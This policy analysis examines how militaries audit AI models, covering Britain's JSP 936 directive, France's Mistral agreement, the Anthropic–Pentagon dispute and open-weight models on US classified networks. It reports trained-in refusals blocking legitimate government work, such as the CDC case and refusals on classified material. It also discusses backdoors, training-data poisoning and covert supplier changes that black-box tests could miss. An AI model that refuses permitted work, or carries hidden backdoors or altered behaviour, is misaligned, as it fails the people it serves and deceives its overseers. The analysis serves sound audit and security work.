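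### A downloaded model that summarises intelligence

Imagine a British Army team that downloads an open-weight model from a foreign developer to summarise intelligence reports on a Secret network. The team fine-tunes it on old reports paired with analysts' summaries, then quantises it to fit the available machine. Under the directive, the team's file would need to contain:

- an ethical risk assessment, a risk rating and the approval that goes with it;
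- a description of the operating context, including the types of report the model may summarise and who may rely on the results;
- enough information about the model for the risk owner to understand the risk of reusing it (the directive recommends, but does not require, that this include its assumptions, dependencies, known errors and weaknesses);
- the provenance of all data used to train and test the model, including data from third parties;
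- a statement of AI ethics assurance, because the model comes from outside Britain;
- hazard and security analyses, with a list of the remaining vulnerabilities;
- a justification for the software libraries that run the model, and evidence that the team checked their output;
- test results for normal, unusual and out-of-scope reports, including a check that fine-tuning did not damage what the model could already do;
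- monitoring records and a procedure for approving further changes.

The team must also label the system as AI-based and state on each summary that AI helped to produce it. Adding a fingerprint for each version of the weights would be sensible. The directive doesn't mention fingerprints by name, but without them an auditor would struggle to match test results to the file in use.

The team can produce most of this itself. Suppose it has 5,000 old reports and sets aside 500 for a separate verification team, which finds that the model leaves out an important fact in 10 of them. The risk owner then has to decide whether a 2% error rate is acceptable for this use. Testing on the same 500 reports would reveal almost nothing about a backdoor triggered by a phrase that none of them contains.

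The data provenance record is the difficult one, because the team can account for its 5,000 reports but probably not for the text on which the developer trained the model. The directive requires this record partly to ensure that the data "does not contain adversarially introduced vulnerabilities", which is the risk to which an open-weight model is most exposed. The team could look for a developer that publishes its training data, or it could tailor the requirement, test more heavily and have the risk owner accept the remaining risk. It could also abandon the project, since the directive forbids adopting AI where problems with the assurance process itself create too much risk. Most teams would presumably tailor the requirement, and the quality of the audit would then depend on how honestly they described what was missing from the record.

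Buying a closed model would not necessarily solve this. The directive requires the same level of confidence in AI from outside the ministry as in AI built within it, and the defence minister Luke Pollard repeated this in a written answer to Parliament in October 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2025). A paid supplier must demonstrate its competence and argue convincingly that any open-source parts it uses have not undermined confidence in the product. No supplier has agreed to do this for a freely downloaded model, so the ministry's team must do the work itself. The team can at least examine the model's weights, which a closed supplier might refuse to hand over.

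A model trained on classified data must carry at least the same classification as that data. If the team fine-tunes a model on Secret reports, the new weights are Secret too, and the team can no longer send them to the original developer for advice.

### The directive in practice

Evidence on how well teams follow the directive comes mostly from the ministry itself. *Laying the Groundwork*, which summarises the first round of yearly statements, says the ministry's implementation of responsible AI is at a "formative stage". Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. All the statements listed a shortage of suitably qualified people as the most significant challenge, and organisations also reported an urgent need for more consistent contract terms. The report's more favourable finding, that governance matches the level of AI activity, is based on organisations'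 descriptions of themselves.

The contract problem is particularly awkward for audits. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (CSIS, 2026) explains that the ministry wrote its standard intellectual property terms for patents, designs and technical documents, without considering model weights or training data. The directive says that contracts "should consider" access to data, algorithms and models, so a team could consider access, fail to obtain it, and still comply. This is weaker than the "right of access" to weights and training data that CSIS at one point attributes to the directive.

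CSIS recommends standard clauses on rights to weights and data, along with escrow, in which a neutral third party holds copies that the ministry can recover if a supplier fails or refuses access. It also recommends publishing the minimum evidence required for each risk rating, which would partly make up for the lack of pass marks. These proposals have become more urgent since April 2026, when the ministry opened a three-month fast-track process for buying software and AI. Contracts worth more than £20 million previously took an average of 6.5 years to award. The ministry has also launched an AI Model Arena that tests models under realistic and adversarial conditions, but CSIS describes it as a pilot, not a permanent programme.

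### What France has agreed with Mistral

According to the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *L'IA enjeux de défense*, the ministry created its defence AI agency, AMIAD, in May 2024 and had counted more than 400 uses of AI, from ideas to working systems. In March 2025, the ministry announced that AMIAD had signed a preliminary agreement with Mistral, with the aim of building closer strategic ties.

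Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*, which cites the ministry's press release, describes the fuller agreement that followed, a three-year framework with AMIAD in charge. The ministry notified it on 16 December 2025 and announced it on 8 January 2026. It covers the armed forces, the ministry's departments and affiliated bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service, as The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) reports. A framework agreement sets general terms under which public bodies can place orders, so it does not show how much anyone has deployed.

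The public statements answer only some of an auditor's questions:

| Question | What is public | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| What does Mistral supply? | Models, software and services, including fine-tuning | The particular models and versions |
| Are the models open-weight? | Nothing specific to this agreement | Whether the ministry uses Mistral's open-weight models, its closed ones or both |
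| Whose hardware runs them? | "France's own infrastructure", in Mistral's words | Which machines, who owns each one and who has administrator access |
| Who may inspect or modify them? | Mistral will fine-tune models | Whether AMIAD may examine the weights, alter them or keep them after three years |
| Who oversees the arrangement? | AMIAD | The tests it applies and whether anyone outside the ministry sees the results |

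Mistral has published the weights of some models and kept others closed, so the answer to the second question depends on the model. The ministry could keep its copy of an open-weight model after the agreement ends, subject to the licence. Whether it could keep using a closed model would depend on terms that the parties have not published.

The statement about hardware comes from a LinkedIn post, quoted in January by Leo Marchandon of Reuters, in which Mistral said the arrangement would ensure "full control over critical data and technologies". "France's own infrastructure" most naturally means computers the state owns, but it could also include private data centres on French soil. Tech Newsday's *France taps Mistral AI for sovereign defence AI rollout* (2026), a weaker source, refers to both on-premises and private deployments. If a private company runs some of the servers, it could switch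 the model off, so the control would be less than full.

France has suitable machines of its own. In October 2024, the French Ministry of the Armed Forces announced that it was acquiring what it called Europe's largest classified computing capacity dedicated to AI. That would be an obvious place to run Mistral's models, though the published accounts of the agreement do not connect the two.

AMIAD's role also raises a question about its independence. The agency steers the agreement with Mistral. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) describes joint research on robotics, embedded systems and models that handle several kinds of data, as well as work to industrialize key products. AMIAD has its own engineers, so it is well placed to examine a model closely, but it may be less willing to fail a product it helped develop. The Pentagon's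 AI office is in a similar position because it has to both promote and assess AI.

### Evidence or control

JSP 936 is a rulebook and the French agreement is a purchase, so comparing them is a little unfair. France may have demanding test standards that it does not publish, and a British team could buy the same Mistral models. Even so, the two approaches protect against different failures.

If someone had poisoned the training data of a model that both countries use, the British directive would at least require a team to record where the data came from, or explain why it could not, and to consider poisoning in its security analysis. Running the model on French computers would not reveal the poisoning. If a foreign supplier withdrew its model during a crisis, the British team could be left without a working system even if its documentation were perfect, whereas a French unit with the weights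 on a state-owned machine could carry on.

France's choice puts it at a disadvantage if the models it can host are less capable than the best closed ones. But if the ministry holds the weights, it can audit them without asking the supplier. Britain has published the better standard of evidence, while France may well have better access to the models. A serious military audit would need both, and neither arrangement prevents a military from having both.

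### Outside audit under European law

The EU AI Act, the bloc's main law on AI, will not fill the gaps in what the French ministry has published. It excludes systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a private company. The civilian authorities that enforce the Act therefore cannot use it to demand the test records of a purely military system. Any outside audit must rely on national law, parliamentary scrutiny, the contract or the ministry's consent. Britain has left the EU, so the Act does not bind its defence ministry in any case.

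The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. The French agreement also covers bodies that do civilian work, and if the hydrographic service used the same assistant to prepare charts for merchant ships, the Act could apply to that use. This might help an auditor little, since the Act's heaviest duties apply only to uses it classes as high-risk, and drafting or summarising documents would often fall outside that class.

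Mistral has separate duties for the general-purpose models it sells in the EU, including publishing a summary of their training content. An auditor could start from that summary when examining a military version. The summary would not cover defence data that Mistral or AMIAD added later, and would be too coarse to show whether anyone planted something in the original data.

### How common such requirements are

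Many governments have signed up to principles for responsible military AI, but it is hard to find out how many turn them into purchasing requirements. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), list national principles in the United States, Britain, France and Japan, alongside commitments through NATO and several international declarations. They concluded that it "remains difficult to establish" how states that are speeding up their purchases carry out such commitments.

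Goussac and Boulanin drew on public documents, interviews and a closed workshop, so their finding may partly reflect secrecy. France, for example, might have strict contract terms that outsiders never see. But unpublished requirements are of little use to suppliers or allied governments. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, documentation and testing protocols. JSP 936 already covers much of the documentation but doesn't specify acceptable error rates.

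They also argue that states need to be able to test suppliers' claims independently, and observe that governments are working out these questions separately, without a common vocabulary. That makes it harder for one country to reuse another's audit. If a British unit adopted a Mistral model that AMIAD had already tested, its senior officer would still have to be satisfied that the model met British policy. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI when Britain issued version 1.1 of its directive. A standard with agreed tests could save the unit some of that work.

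## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

France is counting on a good working relationship with Mistral, but the Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic broke down in early 2026 over the company's limits on military use of Claude. The lawsuits that followed included detailed claims about what a supplier can do to a closed model after delivering it.

### How the quarrel began

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the history in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Some contractors also built Claude into their own products. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July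 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement.

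In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house AI platform, and the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every AI contract.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what is needed for national defence. Lin observed that invoking the Act would treat Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation would treat it as a danger.

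Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on civilian work. His formal determination is dated 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's lead negotiator, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, by email that he thought the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

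### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two procurement laws to exclude Anthropic, and on 9 March the company challenged them in separate federal courts.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Risk it covers | An adversary sabotaging or otherwise subverting a national security system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data theft or other manipulation of a product |
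| First ruling | 26 March: judge blocks the government's actions | 8 April: court declines to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The Pentagon had kept negotiating after the designation, and officials were discussing the use of Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in sensitive work. She found both facts inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

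The majority in Washington held that the law does not require a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" that the company had noble intentions, but holding that the law applies to what the company does. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the judges read "otherwise manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

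The rulings conflict only in part, because the laws they apply define the risk differently. The Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions, but the judges disagreed about retaliation, which Lin found and the majority rejected.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Morse based the prediction on a small sample, three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive.

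If the majority's reading stands, a restriction that a developer openly trains into its model could count as a supply chain risk. Most commercial models refuse some requests, so the Pentagon would gain considerable power over its suppliers. An auditor would still need a list of the lawful tasks that a model must perform to determine which refusals matter.

### The move to other suppliers

The Washington case did not interrupt the Pentagon's removal of Claude. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work on Palantir's Maven toolkit had moved months earlier.

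An internal instruction in early March had given the department 180 days to migrate, until around 1 September. The migration was slightly late, although Lin's injunction had blocked part of the government's action in the meantime. Michael, who had led the break with Anthropic and was not a neutral judge of the models, said that Maven users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both.

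### Could Anthropic change an installed model?

In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. He added that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors and could "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. In a later statement to the Washington court, he listed ways the company could affect its models before and after delivery.

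In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic denied having a kill switch. The company argued that its staff could not log in to a Pentagon system and that an installed model was static, so it could not drift on its own. But Anthropic accepted that it could influence a model before the Pentagon put it into operation.

By August, in the California case, the Pentagon had largely dropped its claim about remote access. According to Lin's order, it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining fear was that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivering it. The Washington majority's stated concern that the company might manipulate Claude's "design" fits that fear better than the fear of a remote kill switch.

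The record comes close to establishing that Anthropic could not remotely change or disable Claude on a classified network. No one rebutted the company's evidence for this in the California case. But that evidence consisted of Anthropic's own statements, not an independent inspection of the network, and Michael told the Washington court that some influence continued after delivery. It would be reasonable to believe Anthropic on this point and still want an engineer to verify it.

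It remains unsettled whether Anthropic could hide a change in the next version of Claude. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before approving it, mainly by giving it realistic prompts and comparing its answers with earlier results and human responses. Lin noted that the Pentagon's record did not explain why such tests would miss hidden biases. A good technical explanation is that black-box tests can easily miss a backdoor. But this is true of every closed model the Pentagon buys, so it supports auditing all suppliers more than it supports excluding one.

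The Pentagon might reply that Anthropic, unlike other suppliers, had a declared reason to limit its model. That difference is relevant, but a company that announces its objections also tells testers where to look. Anthropic argued similarly in its brief that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the contract.

### How a supplier can influence a closed model

A supplier can affect what its customer can do in ways other than remote control. The table covers a model installed on a classified network, where the military or its contractors run the servers.

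| Route of influence | What the state can check itself | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour trained into the weights | Whether the model performs a wide range of lawful tasks, and how often it refuses | How it will respond to requests unlike those in the tests; how the supplier trained it |
| Filters around the model | Which filters are running, what they block and where they send data | That the supplier's description of an encrypted or very complex filter is complete |
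| Updates | The fingerprint of each new version, and its test results before approval | The supplier's account of what it changed and why |
| Support staff | Who has access, what they are allowed to do and what they did in each session | Technical advice that the state's own engineers cannot evaluate |
| Contract terms | The permitted uses, expiry dates and rights during a dispute | That the supplier will keep to the terms and offer acceptable ones next time |

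Trained-in behaviour is the hardest of these for a customer to deal with. A developer trains the model by rewarding some responses and not others, and the resulting tendency to refuse certain requests becomes part of the weights. The customer has no setting that reliably turns it off. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. According to Lin's order, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests the CDC suspected malice. So a refusal can obstruct legitimate work by accident, and the customer may need the supplier's help to remove it.

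There is less evidence of refusals in military work. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that the appeal record describes Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. The article is partisan and names the wrong judge as author of the majority opinion, so its account needs checking against the record. The account is at least plausible, since Anthropic acknowledges that standard versions of Claude may refuse to work with classified material and says it trained Claude Gov to handle such material better.

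The two courts gave different accounts of whether Anthropic's restrictions were technical, but the accounts can both be true. Lin found that Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was purely contractual and that the company had no technical means of enforcing it. The Washington majority relied on Anthropic's own acknowledgement that it "encodes restrictions into Claude". A company may be unable to stop a particular use on an isolated network and still have trained the model to resist some kinds of request.

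A test could measure how much this matters in practice. Suppose a unit gives Claude Gov 500 lawful requests from its ordinary work and the model refuses 15, or 3%. The unit could then see which subjects led to refusals. Even that low rate might be unacceptable if all 15 refusals involved urgent threat warnings.

Filters turned out to be a minor issue on Claude Gov. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect activity Anthropic considers harmful as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives prompts a risk score. According to Lin's findings, Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block or change an answer. The Pentagon's engineers could verify this by inspecting the installed software and checking where it sends data. Under OpenAI's cloud arrangement, by contrast, OpenAI runs and updates the filters itself.

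Updates also give the military a good chance to catch unwanted changes. Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a replacement. The military can fingerprint, test and reject the new model, but then it has to keep using an older one while competitors improve. Michael said that the leading model changes every month, perhaps every week. A supplier could therefore put pressure on the military by withholding its next version.

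The Pentagon said that cleared Anthropic engineers might affect a model after delivery. Anthropic responded that only the Pentagon could give them access, and that they would work under the Pentagon's direction and oversight. Session logs and a rule that two people approve each change would make that claim fairly easy to check.

The contract caused the most trouble, although it placed no technical limit on Claude. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the company's limits. Anthropic denied wanting any approval role in operations and said it had offered contract wording that disclaimed one. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions beyond its usage policy. A purely contractual limit can still affect an operation, because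 officers who respect their contracts will plan around a prohibition. NSPM-11, which Trump signed three months after the designation, forbids outside control of such systems, but it is unclear whether a contractual limit on use counts as outside control.

### Who decides what Claude may do

The Pentagon's case rests on the chain of command. Congress and the courts set the limits of lawful force, and commanders answer to elected leaders for what they do within those limits. In a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, acting attorney general Todd Blanche argued that military authority and operational control belong to the commander-in-chief and the department. A private company is not accountable in the same way, and its policy could change with its management. If several suppliers each imposed their own limits, a commander might have to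 work out during an operation what each model was allowed to do. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes the related point that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

This is a strong argument about who should make military decisions, and Anthropic said it agreed that the Pentagon makes them. It is less persuasive as an explanation for the designation. The government told the California court in March that it would not have acted if Anthropic had accepted its terms, but later told the same court that it feared hidden changes to Claude regardless of its contractual rights. Accepting the terms would have settled the dispute over permitted uses, but it would not have made Claude's weights easier to inspect.

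Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. On autonomous weapons, Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough and that a mistake could kill civilians or American troops. Anthropic has seen Claude fail in ways that a customer may not have, so its warning should be taken seriously. The Pentagon could also test that claim. If a future model met a demanding standard, this objection would be much weaker.

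Testing could not fully resolve Anthropic's objection to surveillance. The company worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is partly a question of reliability. But it also argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI can do with large amounts of personal data, and a perfectly accurate model would make that problem worse. Anthropic was in effect declining to support something that might be legal, which a private supplier is normally free to do. According to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), its lawyer said at the May hearing that the government could choose not to buy a model that failed to meet its needs.

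Both sides could have had most of what they wanted by simply ending their work together. The Pentagon was free to choose suppliers that accepted its terms, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move its work elsewhere. The problem is harder when only one supplier has a good enough model, because that supplier's refusal then limits what the military can do.

### What the case shows about dependence

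The Pentagon had let itself get close to that position. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute, because any supplier might fall behind its rivals. Replacing Claude then took about half a year, even with orders from the President and several capable competitors available. That is a long time if a supplier becomes unavailable during a war, but it also shows the dependence was temporary.

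The government chose to stop using Claude, and Hegseth required Anthropic to keep providing its services during the phase-out. Claude did not become unavailable in the middle of an operation, and Lin's account of the record contains no instance of Anthropic disabling or sabotaging a military system. The dispute is therefore weak evidence that suppliers will cut off their military customers, though it is much better evidence that a customer and supplier can fall out over the terms of their next contract.

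The May agreements with eight companies make the Pentagon less vulnerable to a similar break but do not make closed models easier to inspect. Each model has its own trained-in refusals and update schedule, so testers will learn little about Grok from testing ChatGPT. A military that wants to switch quickly would have to keep its test tasks ready and run them on the backup model in advance.

Holding Claude's weights on state-owned hardware would have secured the Pentagon's existing copy, but that copy would still have refused the same requests. The Pentagon's engineers could have tried to remove the refusals by fine-tuning, if the licence allowed it, but would then have had to check that they had not damaged the model's other abilities. If Anthropic was right that Claude was not accurate enough to select targets, holding the weights would not have changed that.

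## Open-weight models on American classified networks

Defence contractors were trying out open-weight models well before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. OpenAI released two, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. By November, WIRED was reporting strong interest from the military and its contractors, who saw a chance to run AI offline and adapt it to sensitive work, according to CSET's *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025). The dispute over Claude gave the Pentagon another reason to want models that no supplier can withdraw. But the best open-weight models, not all of which the Pentagon can freely use, are less capable than the best closed ones.

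### What the Pentagon has fielded

In May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies that "will provide resources to deploy their capabilities" at Impact Levels 6 and 7, for "lawful operational use". The agreements were not themselves deployments, and the department did not name any models or say when anyone could use them. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details. In July Senator Warren's office (2026) wrote to the Pentagon about the agreements, raising the possible misuse of these tools and how much Congress and the public learn about their use.

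Two of the eight companies, NVIDIA and Reflection, matter most here. NVIDIA, the chip maker, develops the Nemotron family of open-weight models, which its agreement presumably covers. Reflection is a start-up, backed by NVIDIA, that set out to build a leading American open-weight model. It had no public frontier model when the Pentagon announced their agreement. The forecasting company FutureSearch dates Reflection's first flagship release, Beam, to 16 October 2026, and notes that Reflection presented Beam 1.0 as a quick preview, trained in under four weeks on fairly modest computing power. Reflection may have shown officials something privately before May, but its place on the list is not evidence that anyone had audited a finished model.

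Palantir, whose Maven toolkit brought Claude onto classified networks, has announced a product based on Nemotron. According to NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments*, agencies will run customised Nemotron models on their own air-gapped machines, train them on their own data and own the resulting weights. This would give the government more control than any other arrangement the Pentagon has announced. But NVIDIA sells both the models and the hardware, and it was describing Palantir's plans, not a system that soldiers or analysts already use.

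In August 2026, EdgeRunner AI, a start-up that builds models for laptops and other machines without a network connection, announced EdgeRunner-Camo, an open-weight model that it tuned with the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center. The company claimed that the model cut error rates by up to 37% on six new Army benchmarks (Intelligence Community News, *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*). It also said the models "will be deployed", so deployment was still only planned. Defense One (2026) reported in April that one supplier of offline models had contracts or research agreements with special operations forces and was working with the Navy to put its software on submarines and warships.

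The table sets this evidence of use beside what each developer publishes about training.

| Model | Public evidence of military use | What the developer publishes |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Contractors tested and tuned it in 2025 | Weights, but not the training data |
| EdgeRunner-Camo | Developed with the Army; deployment announced | Test results and methods in a separate report; the announcement does not name the model underneath |
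| Nemotron (NVIDIA) | NVIDIA has an agreement for classified networks; Palantir has announced a product | Weights, training software, recipes and part of the training data |
| Beam (Reflection) | The company has an agreement for classified networks, which predates the model | Weights and tools for running and customising it, but not the full training data or process |

Nemotron gives auditors the most material to examine. When NVIDIA introduced the Nemotron 3 family in December 2025, it committed to publishing the training recipes and all the data it had the right to redistribute. An auditor could search that data for planted material but would still have to trust NVIDIA about the rest. Reflection's Beam, a more typical release, came without the complete pretraining data (the text from which a model first learns) or the full training pipeline, according to Turing Post.

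If Camo's developers started from another company's open-weight model, an auditor has to trace that model's history as well as Camo's own. The announcement gives no information about any earlier model. The Army's AI centre presumably knows the full history, but an allied army offered Camo would need to ask about it.

### A small model against GPT-5

Most of these announcements contain no test results that outsiders can examine. The best public evidence on a military open-weight model comes from an earlier EdgeRunner project. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by EdgeRunner employees, compares that project's model with GPT-5, then one of the strongest closed models.

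The team began with military documents and websites. One language model summarised each document, a second wrote questions and answers from it, and a third accepted, corrected or discarded each pair. The team trained gpt-oss-20b on the resulting 1.6 million records, then quantised it. They tested the quantised version, which was a good choice because that is the version a soldier's laptop would run.

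The team used four sets of test questions: 180 on infantry and other combat arms, 446 on battlefield medicine, 142 on cyber operations and 5,000 on general military knowledge. Both models answered at low, medium and high reasoning settings, which control how much a model reasons before answering. A separate AI model graded the answers. Of the twelve comparisons, EdgeRunner's model scored higher in three, GPT-5 scored higher in two, and the other seven showed no statistically significant difference.

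FitzGerald and colleagues describe this as parity, which is too generous. A small test can fail to detect a large difference. On the 142 cyber questions at the medium setting, EdgeRunner's model made about 39% more errors than GPT-5, with a standard error of 56 percentage points, so the true gap could be large in either direction. The difference in medicine would matter to a medic. EdgeRunner's model at the high setting had an error rate 52% above that of GPT-5 at medium, while GPT-5 at high had an error rate 10% below that same baseline.

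The result on general military knowledge is more encouraging. The test has 5,000 questions, enough to detect small differences, and EdgeRunner's model made about 5% fewer errors than GPT-5 at medium. However, the team generated the questions with a version of the process that had produced its training data. It removed close matches and had three Army officers vet the questions, but a model trained on such material may still have an advantage, and FitzGerald and colleagues acknowledge that some bias may remain.

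They keep the test questions private for national security reasons but invite any member of the US military or civil servant to request an audit of the data and methods, which is unusually open for a defence supplier. Until an independent auditor publishes a result, the study is decent evidence that tuning can make a small model competitive on questions about military doctrine, and weaker evidence for anything else. GPT-5 has also had several successors since the study.

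### Choosing a weaker model

A general-purpose assistant has to handle more than doctrine, and open-weight models trail closed ones by more on this broader range of tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using data from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and calculated how long it had been since the best closed model had scored no higher. The lag averaged four months. The difference in score averaged 8 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

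The two figures don't quite match. The leading models have recently gained about 15 points a year on the index, so a four-month lag works out as follows:

15 points × 4/12 = 5 points

Most of the missing 3 points come from Epoch's lenient definition of catching up. Epoch repeatedly resampled its benchmark data and counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed model if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If the open-weight model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grows to six months, or 7.5 points. A planner who wants a single number should probably use six months.

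Other measures give lags in the same range:

| Measure | Date | Leading open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | January–May 2026 | Kimi K2.6, from April | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, version 4.1 | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, separate cyber tasks | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
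| AISI, simulated attacks on whole networks | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch's cyber index | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The Artificial Analysis figure comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a researcher's personal page that draws on the company's data. On version 4.1 of the index, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The lag of 3.4 months is the time since a closed model first reached 51, so it doesn't measure how long GLM-5.2 would need to reach 60. The index's points are on a different scale from Epoch's.

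Cyber operations are a useful case because a military might want the best available model for them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested models on 70 separate tasks, from some a data analyst could manage to others that need an expert. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on these tasks. AISI also ran longer tests in which a model had to carry an attack through a simulated company network on its own. One had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that test, GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it.

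AISI treats the longer tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. They may be closer to what a cyber unit needs, though, since a model that does well on single steps can fail at a long operation. AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so open-weight models seemed to be catching up. But it warned that these models might not match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the more recent estimate of 6 to 7 months. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so the higher figure doesn't prove that the gap has widened again.

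All these figures may be too low. Epoch suspects that developers of open-weight models tune them to public benchmarks more than developers of closed models do, and it can't score closed models that companies haven't released. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public with private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Its evidence is also imperfect, because people who run private tests often access open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting can make a model look worse than it is.

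The newsletter Interconnects makes a different criticism, that Epoch tests coding with very basic tools, as do the US government's evaluators at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Developers train their models to work with much better software. A military that builds good tools around a model might therefore see a different gap from the published one, and would have to run its own tests to find out.

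### The best open-weight model the Pentagon may use

The leading open-weight models in the table all come from Chinese developers, and American law bans the Pentagon from using some Chinese models. For U.S. government buyers, the relevant gap is between the best closed model and the best open-weight model from an American or allied company.

Epoch's May data gives a rough idea of how far open-weight models trail the frontier. GPT-5.5 Pro, a closed model from April 2026, scored 159.35. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.60, almost 8 points lower. The American open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 140.79, over 18 points below GPT-5.5 Pro and lower than o1, a closed model that OpenAI released in December 2024. In April 2026, a unit restricted to gpt-oss-120b was therefore at least 16 months behind the frontier, while a unit that could use any open-weight model was perhaps six months behind.

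This overstates the current gap, because gpt-oss-120b was already eight months old by then. Epoch had not yet scored Gemma 4, which Google released in April 2026, and NVIDIA has since released Nemotron 3 Ultra. Newer American models probably fall somewhere between gpt-oss-120b and the Chinese leaders. FutureSearch gives Reflection an 11% chance of having the top open-weight model at any point before 2028, so the Pentagon shouldn't count on that company to close the gap soon.

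How much this lag matters depends on the job. For a tool that answers questions about Army manuals, EdgeRunner's results suggest that a tuned small model may be good enough. For finding flaws in an unfamiliar network, a lag of a year or more could determine whether the operation works. Field computers also can't run the largest models. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from up to a year earlier, but that finding wasn't limited to American models.

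### Time spent on testing

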